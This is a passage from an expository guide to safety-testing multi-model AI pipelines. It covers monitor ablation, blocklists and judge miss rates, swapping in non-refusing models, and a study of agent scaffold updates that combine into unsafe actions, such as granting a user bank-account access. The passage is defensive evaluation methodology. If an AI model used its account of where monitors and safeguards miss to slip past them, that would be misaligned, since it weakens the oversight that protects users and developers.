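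Several wordings of one request don't count as independent trials, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Testing 100 requests in three wordings each therefore gives less information than testing 300 different requests. Karne used three wordings of every request and accounted for their dependence by resampling whole requests when calculating the margins of error.

### Finding what each part contributes

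After measuring the final output, the tester can check whether the monitor does anything useful by turning it off, recording which harmful requests the rest of the pipeline fulfils, and calculating the share of those that the monitor would have flagged. It's best to run each request several times, as Karne did, since a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt. The monitor's threshold should be the one the product will use.

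Some monitors can also send a decision to a person, and the tester has to decide how to count those cases. One of Yang's judges did this for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't, and changing how such cases were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. If nobody reads an app's review queue, the tester should count them as missed, unless the software holds the action until somebody decides.

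The tester then removes the other parts one at a time, and swaps each model for another while keeping the rest the same. A safeguard's score when tested alone doesn't show what it adds to the pipeline. Yang tested a crude blocklist that missed 86% of the actions it should have stopped, but it caught nine that groups of three judges had let through (summed over the four possible groups).

A tester can find out which positions depend most on an aligned model by replacing each model in turn with one that doesn't refuse requests, as Chen and colleagues did with their teams. The homework app's tester could do this with the summarising model and then the answering model. To find out whether missing context causes a failure, the tester can rerun the same requests with the original photograph given to the answering model. If the model now refuses them, a better monitor may be unnecessary.

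A company that rents its models can't do all of this, but it can replace one provider's model with another's and compare the final outputs.

The next step is to compare the app with the best single model available to the user, given the whole request and then all the parts in turn, as in Jones and colleagues' baselines. It also helps to compare the results request by request, because the app and the best single model might each fulfil 5% of the harmful requests, but not the same ones. If every model refuses a request alone but the app fulfils it, that is a sign that the connections between the models caused the failure.

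The tester should also send harmless requests through every route, including some on sensitive subjects, and record whether users get a useful answer. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because such tests underestimated the false refusals of Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. A pipeline can also seem safe because it garbles its answers, so a low harmful compliance rate is weak evidence of safety if the pipeline can't do ordinary homework.

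A single combined score, like the one from Artificial Analysis, makes it easier to rank many models, but a developer repairing a pipeline needs the two rates separately. Otherwise, a change that makes the app refuse more of everything could look like an improvement.

### Why one clean test isn't enough

These results apply only to the system as it was when it was tested. OpenAI, for example, limits its image findings to the models and safeguard configurations it evaluated. Developers therefore need to retest the whole system after each change, because testing only the changed part may miss a problem.

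*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose scaffolds ("harnesses" in the paper) update themselves from experience. In one example, an update adds a man called Bob to a group with permission to use bank accounts, and another stores the details of an account in the agent's memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to an account, but the two together do.

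The researchers looked for such failures among pairs of updates by running the original scaffold, each update alone, and both together. They kept a pair only if the original and both single-update versions were safe and still useful. They counted a failure if the combined version acted unsafely and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible.

Three updates need eight configurations:

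| Configuration | Number of versions | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | Safe and useful |
| One update | 3 | Safe and useful |
| Two updates | 3 | Safe and useful |
| All three updates | 1 | A failure if unsafe |

This design rules out the possibility that a single update or pair caused a failure on its own, since all of them had already passed. A tester who checked only single updates and pairs would have approved every triple that later failed.

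| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

Overall, 43 pairs and 18 triples failed. The updates came from existing methods for improving an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and nobody designed them to cause harm.

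The percentages are weak evidence of how often real products fail. All the AgentDojo tests were variations on one banking task, a refund calculation, and the researchers had only one memory update and one tool update for it. Every triple must therefore have combined those two updates with one of nine prompt updates. A single awkward tool could account for many of the 15 failures. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether such failures occur, not how common they are.

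The experiments also all used one model, Qwen3-32B. They tested changes to a scaffold, so the results may not apply directly to swapping one model for another, although the eight-configuration design would also work for testing such swaps.

Chance can also mislead anyone who reuses this design. Suppose all eight configurations had the same 5% failure rate and the tester ran each one once. The first seven would all pass about 70% of the time, and 5% of the triples that got this far would then fail on the eighth run, even though combining the updates made no difference. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the agents' actions for evidence of an interaction. Repeating each configuration several times would reduce it further.

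Testing the whole scaffold after each update helped, but one existing method that does this missed 6 of the 22 failing AgentDojo pairs, because a test run exercises only some of the ways updates can interact. A memory may go unused during the test, then matter a month later when a customer's question makes the system retrieve it.

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. It maps groups of updates that might interact, and checks an action when all the updates in a group are active. With the monitor, 2 of the 22 failures remained. This somewhat supports Li and Zhao's case for checking actions as they happen, but the monitor judged safety by the benchmark's own criterion, which a real product wouldn't have. The result therefore mainly shows that the monitor checked at the right moments.

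### Choosing which combinations to test

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a scaffold has three kinds of component with $n$ versions of each, there are

$$3n^2+n^3$$

combinations that include at least two kinds. With ten versions of each, that is 1,300, and adding one more version creates another 120. In Zhang's tests, checking every action as it happened added between 80 and 140 seconds per task. The selective monitor checked between a fifth and a third of the actions and added 20 to 33 seconds.

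Software engineers often handle this by choosing tests that cover every small combination of components, without testing every complete combination. Suppose a pipeline has four positions and a choice of three models for each. There are 81 complete pipelines, but a well-chosen set of nine includes every pair of choices, and a well-chosen set of 27 includes every group of three. With 300 harmful requests per pipeline, covering the pairs takes 2,700 runs, covering the groups of three takes 8,100, and testing every pipeline takes 24,300.

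The set of nine is a reasonable start for a small team, but it could miss failures that occur only when three particular choices are combined, like the ones Zhang and colleagues found. If one of the nine does badly, the tester also has to swap its models back one at a time to find the cause. The larger set is easier to justify where an error could do serious damage, such as in an agent that can move money.

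Testers should always include every pipeline that already serves customers, every route that users can choose for themselves, and every pipeline with no monitor after its last model. In the homework app, this means testing photographed questions and the fallback before trying combinations that the company might use next year.

Models from different companies still need to be tested together, because they can fail in the same ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against treating the number of companies or model families as a sign that models will fail differently. It cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Picking models whose answers differ in meaning didn't reliably reduce shared failures either. It is safer to record which harmful requests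 each model fulfils and which ones each monitor misses, then look for overlap.

A short first round can save money. With 60 requests per pipeline, a tester would find at least one failure about 98% of the time if the true failure rate were 6%, but only about 45% of the time if it were 1%. Testers can therefore use the first round to identify pipelines with high failure rates, but not to conclude that the others are safe.

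Small differences take many more requests to detect. A tester needs roughly 2,300 requests for each pipeline to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, if the two sets of requests are independent. Sending the same requests to both pipelines, as OpenAI did with its image models, usually reduces that number because difficult requests then affect both results.

Testing many pipelines also produces statistical false alarms. OpenAI's comparison with Images 2.0 covered two models, three outcomes, and nine policy areas plus the total, for a total of 60 tests at the 5% level with no correction for multiple testing. Up to three could be expected to look significant even if nothing had changed. A tester who picks the worst of 20 pipelines should therefore measure it again with new requests before rebuilding the product because of that result.
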